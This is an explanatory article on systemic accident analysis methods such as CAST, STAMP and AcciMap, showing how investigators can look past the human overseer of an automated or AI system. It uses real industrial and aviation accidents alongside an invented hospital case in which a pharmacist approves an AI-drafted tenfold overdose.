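# Systemic accident analysis of failures in AI-assisted and automated systems

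## What does it mean to blame the overseer of an automated system?

In systemic accident analysis, investigators look for causes among the managers, designers and regulators who shaped a system, as well as the people present when it failed. Safety researchers developed the approach in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and chemical production. They now also apply it to automated vehicles, AI tools in hospitals and AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools. Many of these systems have a person assigned to catch their mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the easiest explanation is that this person failed to notice it.

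An overseer is someone assigned to watch an automated system and step in when it fails. The safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was an overseer. So is a doctor who checks an AI system's reading of a scan, or an engineer who approves an agent's actions before they take effect. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines such oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, with success measured by whether harm becomes less frequent and less severe. The paper also warns that a badly designed arrangement can give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

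Agency would require four conditions, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes from earlier work. An effective overseer has the means to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state (not exhausted or drunk, for instance) and wants to do the job properly. Motivation is largely up to the overseer, though a long shift can reduce it. The means to intervene and the knowledge to recognise a problem come mostly from other people, who design the screen, set the workload and write the rules.

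Investigators often describe a lapse in monitoring as automation complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system that is usually reliable. The term describes the overseer's behavior without explaining it, though it sounds like a judgment of character. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when operators have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

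### An invented example

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital pharmacist checks 240 medication orders drafted by an AI system during each eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each order. One draft in 400 contains a serious error, an average of 0.6 per shift. If the errors fall at random, slightly more than half of all shifts contain none, and the pharmacist spends over 13 hours checking, on average, for each serious error.

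Suppose an AI system at a hospital drafts a tenfold overdose and a pharmacist approves it. The pharmacist's screen showed the draft but hid the source note behind it. The hospital had switched off a dose alert after too many false alarms and had cut a second checker to save money. The incident form entry reads "pharmacist failed to notice".

The entry is true. Blaming the overseer, in the sense used here, means treating it as the explanation of the accident and asking nothing further.

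### Why investigators stop at the person

Blame can fall on an overseer without anyone having bad motives. An overseer usually acts last, so the act or omission is close to the harm, and it also leaves a record. A cabin camera films a safety driver, and pharmacy software can log who approved an order and when, but the meeting that abolished the second checker may have left no record that an investigator would think to check. In *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques*, a survey for radiation oncology, Wong and Pawlicki (2025) observe that analysts who think in terms of events concentrate on the most visible factors, which tend to be near the accident and on the front line.

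Another reason is that investigators work backwards from the harm, asking what came before each event, and find it hard to continue the search "through" a human being. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), the main statement of one systemic approach, takes this point from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. Investigators can trace a ruptured tank to corrosion, but a missed overdose may have no event behind it, only a screen layout that somebody chose long ago. Leveson adds that operator error can be a politically convenient finding, and that organisations generally record operators' actions when they cause harm but not when they prevent it, so any overdoses that the pharmacist caught on earlier shifts would not appear on the form.

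The act is also easy to judge once everyone knows how it turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a past outcome as more likely or more foreseeable than it was. People seldom realise how much knowing the outcome has changed their view.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975 with three experiments, reported in *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, in which participants who learned that an event had occurred came to see it as relatively inevitable. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one successful replication of this work, with 890 participants and a moderate effect, and two failures. The wider evidence is stronger, since researchers have found the bias in many experimental and real-world settings, as Fischhoff (2025) recounts in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research*. He also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so an investigator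 who merely resolves to be fair to the pharmacist will probably not succeed. Helping people reconstruct the earlier point of view might reduce the bias, according to Fischhoff.

Knowing the outcome of a decision also affects how people judge it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues confirmed this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), which replicated a 1988 experiment. A two-minute check that would look adequate if the dose was right looks negligent if the dose was wrong. In its advice on traps for investigators, the Civil Aviation Authority of New Zealand treats phrases such as "the pilot should have" as a sign that the writer has judged a decision using knowledge the pilot lacked.

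Experience does not appear to protect investigators from a bias towards blaming the worker. In *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, MacLean and Dror (2023) gave professional investigators and undergraduates a summary of a workplace event that implicated a worker and a tyre equally. Both groups leaned towards the worker as the cause. When the researchers included two earlier studies that used the same summary, the lean was 0.97 standard deviations among professionals and 0.32 among the comparison group, and the professionals were confident that they had been objective. The professionals' stronger lean is troubling, although all three studies used one short text about one event, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real inquiries.

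### How a cause gets its rank

Investigators who look beyond the overseer still have to rank the causes they find. The principal cause is the one they rank first, and a contributing factor is any other condition that they think helped cause the accident. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, calls the principal cause the "probable cause". In one minor case, a tug driver pushed a regional jet back into another aircraft while a colleague on foot, the wing walker, was signalling to stop. The NTSB gave the probable cause as poor communication between the two and the driver's "failure to properly monitor the wing walker". Lightning in the area had kept the ground crew from wearing headsets, which the NTSB listed as a contributing factor.

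The formal definitions of cause and contributing factor do not explain that order. *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes both from the investigators' manual of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport. The manual defines a cause as an action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and a contributing factor as one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. Nearly everything that meets the first definition also meets the second. Leveson concludes that the distinction has no firmer basis than the choice of a single "root cause".

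In practice, people decide what counts as the cause of an accident. At the NTSB, the five board members vote on the probable cause and can change the staff's draft (NTSB, 2024). Aerossurance describes their debate over the crash of an air-ambulance helicopter at Frisco, Colorado. The draft listed the pilot's actions first, and Robert Sumwalt, then a board member, objected that "it points to the last person who made the last mistake". Working from the same facts, the board ranked two other causes first, a hydraulic check that had drained the system's pressure and the lack of a noticeable alert, and moved the pilot's actions to the contributing factors.

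Whether a problem is labelled a "cause" can affect how soon it is fixed. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. Earlier incidents had led to a bulletin proposing changes to the flight-control computers on that type of aircraft. According to Leveson, the bulletin classed the changes as recommended rather than mandatory because nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents. The airline put off the changes until the computers next needed repair.

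The NTSB seems to be changing how it assigns probable cause. According to The Air Current (2026), an aviation news service, its probable causes have often focused on the acts just before an accident and left institutional failures among the contributing factors. But when a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the board went beyond the four missing bolts and included Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the probable cause.

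### Event chains and systemic accounts

An event chain explains an accident as a series of events, each triggering the next. In the pharmacy, the AI system drafts an overdose, and the pharmacist opens the order and approves it. The natural remedy is to interrupt the series at one point, by telling the pharmacist to take more care or by adding another check. A systemic account starts with what the parts of the hospital were supposed to do to keep wrong doses away from patients, then explains why together they failed to do it. It therefore includes the hidden note, the silent alert and the missing colleague from the start, although none of them was an event on the day of the accident.

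Systemic accounts can also contain loops, unlike a linear chain of causes. In a simple example from Wong and Pawlicki, staff make an unsafe move partly because managers wrote a flawed procedure, and the procedure stayed flawed partly because staff had not reported similar moves.

Leveson's most detailed example is the gas leak at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people in 1984. The Indian government blamed the improper cleaning of a pipe. A supervisor should have overseen the cleaning, but the company had abolished that post to cut costs. To save money, managers had also turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical stable, and they had raised the temperature alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C to allow for the warmer chemical. The plant's siren went off twenty to thirty times a week, so nobody could tell a real emergency from a routine alarm. In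 Leveson's view, the worker cleaning the pipe was a minor figure, and if that mistake had not triggered the accident, another would have.

Event chains can include management. In the best-known chain model, James Reason's "Swiss cheese", an accident passes through holes in successive barriers, and the holes include training gaps and staff shortages. Root cause analysis (RCA), the family of investigations that hospitals normally use to trace an event back to underlying causes, can also include management. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tells its RCA teams that every human error must have a preceding cause. But even when a method allows a deeper search, investigators may not carry it out. Wong and Pawlicki cite reviews of completed RCAs in which it was not uncommon for the analysis to stop at human error.

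Three methods push investigators further in different ways:

- CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a procedure for finding out why the people and devices that control a system, from the overseer up to the regulator, failed to keep it safe. It rests on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).
- An AcciMap, which comes from Rasmussen's work, is a diagram of an accident's causes, arranged by level from equipment to government and joined by arrows.
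- A blameless postmortem is a written review of a software incident whose authors assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew.

That assumption of good faith extends beyond software. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply systems safety to AI and ask analysts to presume that operators were trying to avoid failure and judged as well as their information allowed. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* give the same advice and add that listing what people should have done does not explain what they did.

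All three methods depend on evidence that an organisation may not have kept. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that those who monitor AI systems should keep technical logs and organisational records, including records of design changes after release, safeguards, and how people approve or escalate decisions. Without a record of who switched off the dose alert and why, an investigator of the pharmacy error can examine little beyond the pharmacist's actions.

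### Four questions for comparing reports

Four questions make it possible to compare what investigators conclude about the same kind of failure:

1. Which causes do they list?
2. Do they explain the overseer's conduct, or only describe it?
3. Which cause do they rank first?
4. Whom do they tell to act?

A report can pass on some of the four questions and fail on others. It passes on the first if it lists causes beyond the overseer, and on the second if it shows why the overseer's conduct made sense at the time. It passes on the third if a cause in the design or the organisation comes first, and on the fourth if somebody with power over the system has to change something.

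The official report on the 1995 crash of an American Airlines flight near Cali, Colombia, listed defects in the automation but ranked them below the crew's errors. A pilot had typed "R" into the flight computer to select a beacon called Rozo. The computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. As Leveson recounts, the investigators listed two defects of the automation as contributory factors: its display dropped intermediate points on the route, and its names for beacons differed from those on the charts. All four "causes" concerned the crew. One was their failure to go back to basic navigation when the computer "became confusing and demanded an excessive workload". Another was their poor awareness of their position, which the investigators did not link to the display that had helped to produce it.

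The NTSB's members can also rank an overseer's lapse first and still ask mostly other people to change. According to *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB may address recommendations to regulators, manufacturers, local governments or companies. A familiar failure is to ask only the workers to change. By Leveson's figures, coupling accidents killed 16,000 American railway workers between 1888 and 1894, and managers held that nothing could be done except to tell workers to be more careful. Congress required automatic couplers in 1893. Three years later, *Scientific American* reported that the death rate had fallen by 35 per cent.

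In the pharmacy case, investigators might list the hidden note, the disabled alert and the lost colleague, but recommend only that the pharmacist retrain. Their report would pass on the first question and fail on the fourth. If they instead ranked the disabled alert first without asking why the pharmacist approved the order or why the hospital had disabled the alert, the report would pass on the third question and fail on the second. Blame would then probably move from the pharmacist to whoever changed the setting.

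Ranking the overseer first can be correct. A pharmacist who was drunk, or who approved orders unread despite having plenty of time to read them, would lack the fitness or motivation that oversight requires. But the incident form would have the same entry for that pharmacist as for one who checked conscientiously while the source note was hidden. Investigators have to answer the second question before they can tell the two apart.

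## How does CAST explain an overseer's failure to intervene?

An investigator using CAST starts with "pharmacist failed to notice" and then asks what the pharmacist believed about the order and how the hospital's arrangements produced that belief. These questions come from STAMP, the accident model that Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed in 2004.

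### Safety as a problem of control

STAMP begins with safety constraints, the limits that a system must stay within to avoid harm. For example, the pressure in a reactor must never exceed a certain value, and a hospital must never give a patient ten times the intended dose. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Leveson, who attributes accidents to "inadequate control or enforcement of constraints on safety-related behavior". This definition includes accidents in which every part works, as well as those caused by broken parts.

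A controller is any person, organisation or device whose job is to keep something else within its constraints. Controllers issue control actions, such as approving an order or opening a valve, and learn the results through feedback. They choose each action using a process model, which is their picture of the current state of what they control. Wong and Pawlicki list four requirements for control: a suitable goal, the ability to change the system, an accurate enough model of it and a way to learn its actual state. The pharmacist who approved the overdose had a goal and a reject button, but no way to compare the draft with the hidden source note.

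A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training, or become wrong because feedback is incorrect, missing or late. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that this matters more as operators move from running equipment to supervising automation. Besides making random slips, they do the wrong thing because they are confused about the system's state.

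Managers and regulators are controllers too. A control structure shows all of them in one diagram, with control actions running down from each level to the one below and feedback running up.

### An explosion in which the safety devices worked

Leveson used STAMP and the Dutch Safety Board's report to analyse a 2014 reactor explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced the reactor's catalyst pellets during a maintenance stop and were reheating the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene, which reacted with the pellets and gave off gas. When the liquid in a neighbouring vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose faster than the relief valves could release it, even though every protective device had worked as its designers intended.

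Leveson concludes that most of the operators' actions make sense once an investigator knows what they believed and the conditions they worked under. In hindsight they look responsible, because they added heat when the reactor was already too hot, ignored alarms and did not use the manual trip switches. But they had not been trained to start up the plant, and its control software, set up for normal running, gave them almost no help. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the reactor was warming too slowly. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart. Like the plant's designers, they also believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst.

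The belief about the catalyst had once been correct. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, but nobody repeated the original tests, even after the new version had caused similar incidents at other Shell plants. Managers seemed to count on operators to spot anything strange and stop the process, without giving them the information or training to do so. Dutch government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents. The operators at Moerdijk were overseers in much the same position as the pharmacist, because other people depended on their vigilance but had left them unable to see the danger.

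### The five steps of CAST

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) divides an investigation into five steps. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) follows these steps in a case about an algorithm that selected patients for a programme of extra care.

1. **Gather the facts.** Investigators identify the loss, the hazard (a state of the system that can lead to the loss) and the constraint that the system violated. They then list the events and the questions these raise. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered the programme automatically, and those above the 55th went to doctors for evaluation. Black patients in the programme turned out to be much sicker than white patients with the same score, so the algorithm was probably excluding others who needed care.
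2. **Model the control structure.** Walsh and Schulker's diagram connects the algorithm to patients, doctors, administrators and the engineers who built it.
3. **Analyse each controller's part in the loss.** The engineers had trained the algorithm to predict insurance costs as a substitute for medical need, which understates the needs of people who use less care. The administrators approved an algorithm whose workings they could not see.
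4. **Look for flaws across the whole structure.** Doctors, administrators and engineers all lacked feedback on how well the algorithm's choices worked in practice.
5. **Write recommendations.** These included predicting a direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic conditions, and publishing the algorithm's results for different groups.

The analysis is weakest on the doctors, who were the overseers. Walsh and Schulker explain the doctors' conduct in three short points: the model assigned patients automatically, the doctors trusted it, and they showed a similar bias. Saying that the doctors trusted the model explains no more than calling them complacent. A fuller analysis would examine what reasons they had to trust the model and whether anything they saw could have weakened that trust, but an investigator can follow all five steps of CAST without examining either.

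### What investigators ask about a person

The questions about a human controller are the core of the method. Combining the lists in *Engineering a Safer World* and in Wong and Pawlicki gives the following set:

- What was the person responsible for, and what could they control?
- What did they do, or leave undone, that contributed to the loss?
- What did they believe about the situation, and how had they come to believe it?
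- What information did they have, what else did they need, and what could have changed their decision?
- What pressures and conditions affected them?
- Why did the action make sense to them at the time?

Leveson borrows a checklist of pressures and conditions from the researcher Margaret Stringfellow. It covers a person's experience and training, the time and staff available, the design of tools and displays, human limitations, pressure to produce, safety culture, communication, and physical states such as exhaustion or intoxication. Leveson also advises investigators to reconstruct what the person believed at each important event, since a mistaken belief may have formed long before the final action.

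A CAST investigator can report that an overseer was drunk or incompetent, but must then find out why the organisation hired that person, kept them in the post and had no way of noticing the problem.

### Following the questions upwards

The same questions apply to managers and officials. Leveson's teaching example in *Engineering a Safer World* is a toxic gas leak that kills more than 400 people near a chemical plant called Citichem. The plant stores a chemical that reacts violently with water, and rain has probably got into a tank. A maintenance worker finds water there and takes it for condensation. He is working a fourteen-hour day, and nobody checks whether he has removed all the water.

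His manager, who is short of staff and time, accepts the explanation, and nobody at the plant has the job of investigating such a discovery. The plant manager never hears about the water. He is trying to fill a large order because he fears that head office will otherwise close the plant and move production to Mexico. Executives at head office believe that recent incidents resulted from "the employees own errors and negligence". Blaming workers has given the executives a false process model, so they don't see the danger, though they have the money to reduce it.

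City officials have refused to pay for an update to a ten-year-old evacuation plan. They know little about the hazards at the Citichem plant. The company keeps its chemicals secret from competitors, and no law requires it to disclose them to the emergency services.

Because an investigator cannot examine everyone, Leveson's rule is to start with the physical process and move up to whoever can help explain a flaw at the level below. In one air accident, pilots took off from the wrong runway during construction work at an airport. The analyst found that their airport maps were out of date, so the analyst then examined the company that supplied the maps and the US aviation regulator's procedures for keeping them current.

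### The pharmacy overdose

In the control structure for the invented pharmacy case, the AI system drafts each order from a source note, and the pharmacist approves, changes or rejects the draft. A pharmacy manager sets the workload, and a medication safety committee decides which alerts are on. The vendor designed the drafting system and its screen. Executives control the hospital's budget, and a regulator inspects the hospital.

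The case has at least five missing or weak feedback paths:

| Who needed feedback | What they needed to know | What reached them |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | The dose in the source note | Nothing, because the screen hid the note |
| Pharmacist | Whether the drafted dose was extreme | Nothing, because the alert was off |
| Pharmacy manager | How many AI errors pharmacists caught or missed | Only reports of errors that harmed patients |
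| Safety committee | Which real errors the alert had caught | Only complaints about false alarms |
| Vendor | Which drafts pharmacists had to correct | Nothing on a regular basis |

An investigator who examined the whole structure might also find that the committee switched off the alert while the hospital still had a second checker, and that the executives later cut that post, believing the alert was on. Each decision would have looked tolerable because of a safeguard that the other removed. If nobody had the job of comparing the decisions, nobody would have seen that a single pharmacist was now the last defence.

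The finding on the pharmacist could read:

The pharmacist was responsible for approving only correct and safe orders but approved a draft for ten times the intended dose. The pharmacist believed that the draft matched the source note and that the software would flag an extreme dose. The screen did not show the note, and nobody had told pharmacists that the alert for extreme doses was off. The pharmacist had two minutes for each order, and more than half of all shifts contained no serious error, so approving the draft made sense to the pharmacist at the time.

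The finding depends on an interview with the pharmacist. If the pharmacist knew the alert was off, or thought the dose looked odd and approved it anyway, then they did not hold the belief stated in the finding, and the investigator needs a different explanation.

Most of the recommendations would go to people other than the overseer. The vendor could display the source note beside the draft, and the committee could restore the alert for only the most extreme doses. The hospital could require anyone who removes a safeguard to check which others remain. Hiring a second checker again might help less than expected. Wong and Pawlicki warn that duplicate checks can fail for a shared reason, and a colleague looking at the same screen could not see the note either.

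On the four comparison questions, this report lists causes beyond the overseer, explains the overseer's conduct, and directs remedies to people with power over the system, but does not rank any cause first. Leveson writes in *Safety-III*, a paper on healthcare safety, that "There is no such thing as a root cause". The NTSB could use CAST for its analysis but would still need another way to choose a probable cause.

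### How CAST differs from STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same accident model as CAST, but analysts apply it before anything has gone wrong, to find all the ways losses could happen rather than to explain one that did. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards to prevent, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out the scenarios in which those actions could occur.

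If the hospital had carried out STPA before installing the drafting system, the analyst would have asked when a pharmacist's approval could be dangerous. The pharmacist could approve the wrong dose, or approve the right one too late for an urgent case. The analyst would then have asked how a competent pharmacist could do either, and an obvious possibility is that the source note was hidden.

Investigators can reuse a control structure from an earlier STPA. When the evidence does not establish what happened, as with the water in the Citichem tank, they can also use STPA to generate explanations worth checking.

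### Does "unsafe" still mean blame?

Leveson says she aims to find out why events occurred, not whom to blame. Wong and Pawlicki add that CAST analysts avoid phrases such as "failure to", and Entropic Thoughts' *Root Cause Analysis?*, a software engineer's summary of the *CAST Handbook*, warns against phrases like "the operator didn't". Even so, the vocabulary is not neutral. In *Engineering a Safer World*, the diagram for each Citichem manager has the heading "Unsafe Decisions and Control Actions", and some entries say what a manager did not do. One says that the plant manager did not warn the community about building homes near the plant.

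A more serious objection is that the outcome may determine which actions count as unsafe. In *The imperfections of accident analysis*, Hollnagel and Macleod (2019) observe that people constantly adjust their work to conditions, for instance by trading thoroughness for efficiency, and that these adjustments are generally useful. The pharmacist gave the overdose the same two-minute check as the other 239 orders of the shift. If only that approval is called "unsafe", the label seems to reflect the result rather than the pharmacist's conduct.

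Leveson argues in *Safety-III* that safety depends on context, so firing a gun in an empty desert is safe but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is not. Calling an action "unsafe" therefore describes the action in its setting and doesn't imply that the person used poor judgement. Leveson also accepts in *Engineering a Safer World* that hindsight always reveals a safer course, so the investigator must also explain why the person acted as they did.

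The reply is only partly convincing, because the pharmacist could not see the source note, whereas someone firing a gun in a mall can see the crowd. The label "unsafe" may be accurate, but readers who see it without the explanation will probably take it as criticism. Investigators can reduce this problem by writing constraints that do not depend on the result. If the constraint is that nobody approves an order without seeing its source note, then all 240 approvals were unsafe, one of them caused harm, and attention shifts to the screen.

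Investigators may write the constraint only after they know about the loss. Walsh and Schulker identified their hazard from a retrospective study of the care programme's patients, and their constraint is the reverse of that hazard. Leveson partly addresses this problem by comparing the system with government or industry standards that already existed, which makes the judgement less arbitrary. An STPA completed before the accident would give investigators another standard written without knowledge of the outcome.

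Blame may also move up to managers. Leveson guards against this by explaining their decisions in the same way, through pressures and missing information. But every investigation has to stop at some level, and it can't explain the decisions of people at that level by the decisions of those above them. Hollnagel and Macleod regard the search for a cause as a social process that can never be completely free of bias. A control structure at least shows readers whom the investigator chose to include.

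### Time, training and access

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried out CAST with its own staff (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)*). The project manager invited more than 60 people to seminars and workshops. Workshop groups of two to five analysed two real events with an expert on hand, then compared their results with the official reports. Participants noted that most of their findings were missing from those reports, including the reasons for unsafe human behaviour. All participants said they had understood the material.

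These results favour CAST, but the trial was not neutral. Thomas also co-wrote the main guide to STPA with Leveson, and an expert helped the participants. A longer list of causes is also not necessarily more accurate.

The trial is more informative about the effort CAST requires. According to Thomas and colleagues, people gained some familiarity with CAST from reading and lectures but needed supervised practice to become proficient. About a third of the participants could not attend everything, and some became confused about what they had missed. Teams of about four or more produced the most consistent results. Beginners with detailed technical expertise sometimes struggled to keep the analysis at the right level of abstraction.

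Wong (2021), in *Implementing CAST and Designing the STAMP-Enhanced Learning And Reporting System*, says the obstacles to using CAST in healthcare are shortages of time and knowledge. Most incidents in radiation oncology do little or no harm, so fully investigating each one would be a poor use of staff. Wong and Pawlicki suggest limiting the scope, and cite a useful analysis that covered only two levels near the front line. A narrower scope saves time but leaves out the executives and regulators whose decisions CAST is meant to explain. Entropic Thoughts suggests investigating fewer accidents in more depth, on the grounds that the same underlying causes recur.

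Even a trained team needs access to people and records. When Leveson analyzed the Moerdijk accident, she could not find out why the control software lacked an emergency stop, because the published report did not include the reason. The original investigators could have asked the designers.

Wong and Pawlicki summarise a radiotherapy case with the same gap in information. Therapists treated a breast cancer patient in the wrong position because the monitoring software had loaded the wrong reference surface by default. The summary explains their decision well, noting that the software showed the position as within tolerance and that they had checked the board supporting the patient. It also records that the manufacturers' devices did not work together fully, but not what the manufacturers believed or the conditions in which they made their decisions. A hospital investigating the pharmacy overdose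 could face the same problem, since it can interview its own pharmacist but may have no right to question the vendor that hid the source note.

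## How does an AcciMap trace causes from the operator to the regulator?

An AcciMap shows on one page how everyone from operators to governments contributed to an accident. An investigator using CAST works upwards one controller at a time and may need many pages to explain them all. According to *The big picture on accident causation*, which reviews 23 published AcciMaps, AcciMap is arguably the most popular accident analysis method in the peer-reviewed literature.

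### Rasmussen's levels

The AcciMap comes from a theory of how societies control dangerous work. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, divided the system into six levels: government, regulators and industry associations, the company, its managers, its staff, and the work itself. Decisions pass down as laws, regulations, company policies and plans, and people at each level add details to suit local conditions. Information passes up as work logs, incident reports and safety reviews. Leveson's control structures have the same two flows.

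The levels change at different speeds, with technology changing fastest, then management, then law. Rasmussen cites an estimate that US regulators typically need six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules. A hospital might replace its drafting system more than once in that time.

Written rules also cannot anticipate every situation, so nobody follows them exactly. Civil servants can even strike by "working-according-to-rules". After an accident, investigators can therefore easily find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. Rasmussen is not surprised that accident reviews often call human error a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases.

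### How normal work becomes unsafe

Rasmussen describes work as moving within a space with three boundaries: financial failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe performance. Managers push work away from financial failure, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work towards unsafe performance. A safety campaign can counter these pressures, but only while it lasts.

People may not notice this drift, because hazardous systems usually have several defences and losing one has no immediate effect. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences. One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. At different times, people in different departments and companies had added heavy equipment to the ship, allowed excess passengers and cargo, moved the ship to a different port and put the crew under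 time pressure. They were trying to keep costs down in their own part of the business, and none of them could see all the decisions.

The hospital drifted in a similar way because switching off the dose alert and removing the second checker caused no visible harm at first.

Rasmussen thinks, as Leveson does about Bhopal, that a different trigger would very likely have set off such an accident later. He doubts that a wider safety margin helps much, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He would rather make the limit of safe operation visible to the people working near it. In the hospital, that could mean a display showing pharmacists and managers which safeguards were working.

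### Drawing the map

Rasmussen's first AcciMap covered the crash of an oil truck, which *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) later mapped in more detail. The truck left a narrow, slippery road, its tank ruptured, and oil ran into a ditch connected by a stream to a town's drinking water. Above these events, the map has boxes for the transport schedule, the road maintenance plan and the design of the tank. The budgets and regulations behind them are higher still, along with national transport policy.

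Wong and Pawlicki list ten steps in the current procedure:

1. Decide the aim and scope of the analysis.
2. Collect data.
3. Adapt the levels to the system. A small study may need only three.
4. Draw an ActorMap, which shows the people and organisations responsible for safety at each level.
5. Map the flow of events.
6. Identify the contributing factors.
7. Place each factor at the level of the actor it concerns.
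8. Join causes to their effects with arrows.
9. Review and finalise the diagram.
10. Ask subject matter experts to review it.

Rasmussen and Svedung drew the ActorMap last, after combining the maps of several accidents, and used it to decide whose normal work to study. Drawing it earlier gives investigators a list of people to question. In the pharmacy case, the ActorMap would show the pharmacist, the pharmacy manager, the safety committee, the executives, the vendor and the regulator.

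The ten steps do not include recommendations, though Wong and Pawlicki consider them implied. HPOG's *The AcciMap approach*, a practitioner guide from an oil and gas industry group, advises analysts to write at least one recommendation for each factor that somebody could change and to name the party who must act on it.

### What an arrow means

HPOG allows an arrow from A to B only if B would probably not have occurred without A and B resulted directly from A, with no missing step between them. An arrow is therefore a claim about what would have happened without A, so records showing that both occurred are not enough to support it.

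Suppose an analyst draws an arrow from "committee switched off the dose alert" to "software gave no warning". The hospital can check this link by running the same draft through a test copy of the software with the alert on. A second arrow, from "software gave no warning" to "pharmacist approved the overdose", is harder to support because it implies that the pharmacist would have acted on a warning.

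A real overdose shows why that needs evidence. Igene (2021), in *Development and assessment of the reliability and validity of a proposed Medi-Socio AcciMap*, asked health professionals to map a case in which a patient at a San Francisco hospital received 38½ tablets of an antibiotic instead of one. The software did display an alert, but the pharmacist clicked past it. Pharmacists in the invented hospital might also have learned to click past alerts because of the false alarms that annoyed the committee. Logs from before the switch-off would help to settle whether they had, by showing how often pharmacists changed an order after an alert.

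Rasmussen and Svedung numbered boxes in their AcciMap of the truck accident and matched the numbers to notes on the official report, so readers can check the basis for each numbered box.

### The overdose on one page

An AcciMap of the pharmacy case could have ten factors on five levels:

| Level | Factor | Arrow to |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | No rule required vendors to monitor corrected drafts | Vendor had no regular reports of corrections |
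| Vendor and hospital executives | Vendor had no regular reports of corrections | Screen hid the source note |
| Vendor and hospital executives | Executives cut the second checker | Nobody else checked the order |
| Hospital managers | Safety committee switched off the dose alert | Software gave no warning |
| Hospital managers | Pharmacy manager allowed two minutes for each order | Pharmacist approved the overdose |
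| Pharmacy staff | Pharmacist approved the overdose | Patient received the overdose |
| Pharmacy staff | Nobody else checked the order | Patient received the overdose |
| Equipment | AI system drafted a tenfold overdose | Pharmacist approved the overdose |
| Equipment | Screen hid the source note | Pharmacist approved the overdose |
| Equipment | Software gave no warning | Pharmacist approved the overdose |

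The map shows at a glance that four conditions contributed to the approval and that people at three higher levels helped create them. The arrow test also casts doubt on one cause, the executives' decision to cut the second checker's post. A second checker would have used the same screen, so the patient might have received the overdose anyway.

The CAST version showed fewer causes at once but explained them more fully. It showed that the committee and the executives had each removed one safeguard while relying on the other. On the AcciMap, these decisions are in separate boxes with no arrow between them, because neither caused the other. An analyst could add "executives believed the alert was on" as another box, but none of the ten steps specifically requires it.

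Wong and Pawlicki's sketches of a radiotherapy error, which include some details they made up, differ in the same way. A patient refused the usual tattoo that marks where to aim the beam, and staff later treated an area 10 cm from the right place. The AcciMap traces the error to a confusing data sheet and a procedure without enough support. The CAST sketch also includes the therapists' view of the situation. They thought they were using the correct reference mark and had little reason to doubt it, because the plan had passed its check. They also didn't know about a second urgent patient, whom an ambulance crew had brought in without arranging it with them.

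Stanton (2019), in *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, likewise observes that an AcciMap highlights decisions rather than the factors that influenced them. He still recommended it for British road collisions after three experts rated eight methods, including CAST. They judged AcciMap quick, easy to use and able to cover every level. Although AcciMap is built on Rasmussen's theory, it did not capture drift, because a fixed diagram cannot show work becoming less safe over time.

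Judged by the four comparison questions, the pharmacy AcciMap lists causes beyond the overseer and helps investigators direct remedies to people with power over the system. Like CAST, it does not rank any cause first. Whether it explains the overseer's conduct depends on what the analyst writes in the boxes.

### Do empty rows create findings?

An analyst who draws empty rows for managers, regulators and government may feel obliged to fill them. A 2007 training manual by the safety researcher Kate Branford, which Igene reprints, adds to this pressure. Branford tells analysts to fill any gaps in the causal chains and to extend nearly every chain at least as far as the organisation. Her manual also includes a table of possible factors, such as cost cutting and inadequate legislation. Drawing the ActorMap early may similarly make analysts feel they should find a failure for every name on it.

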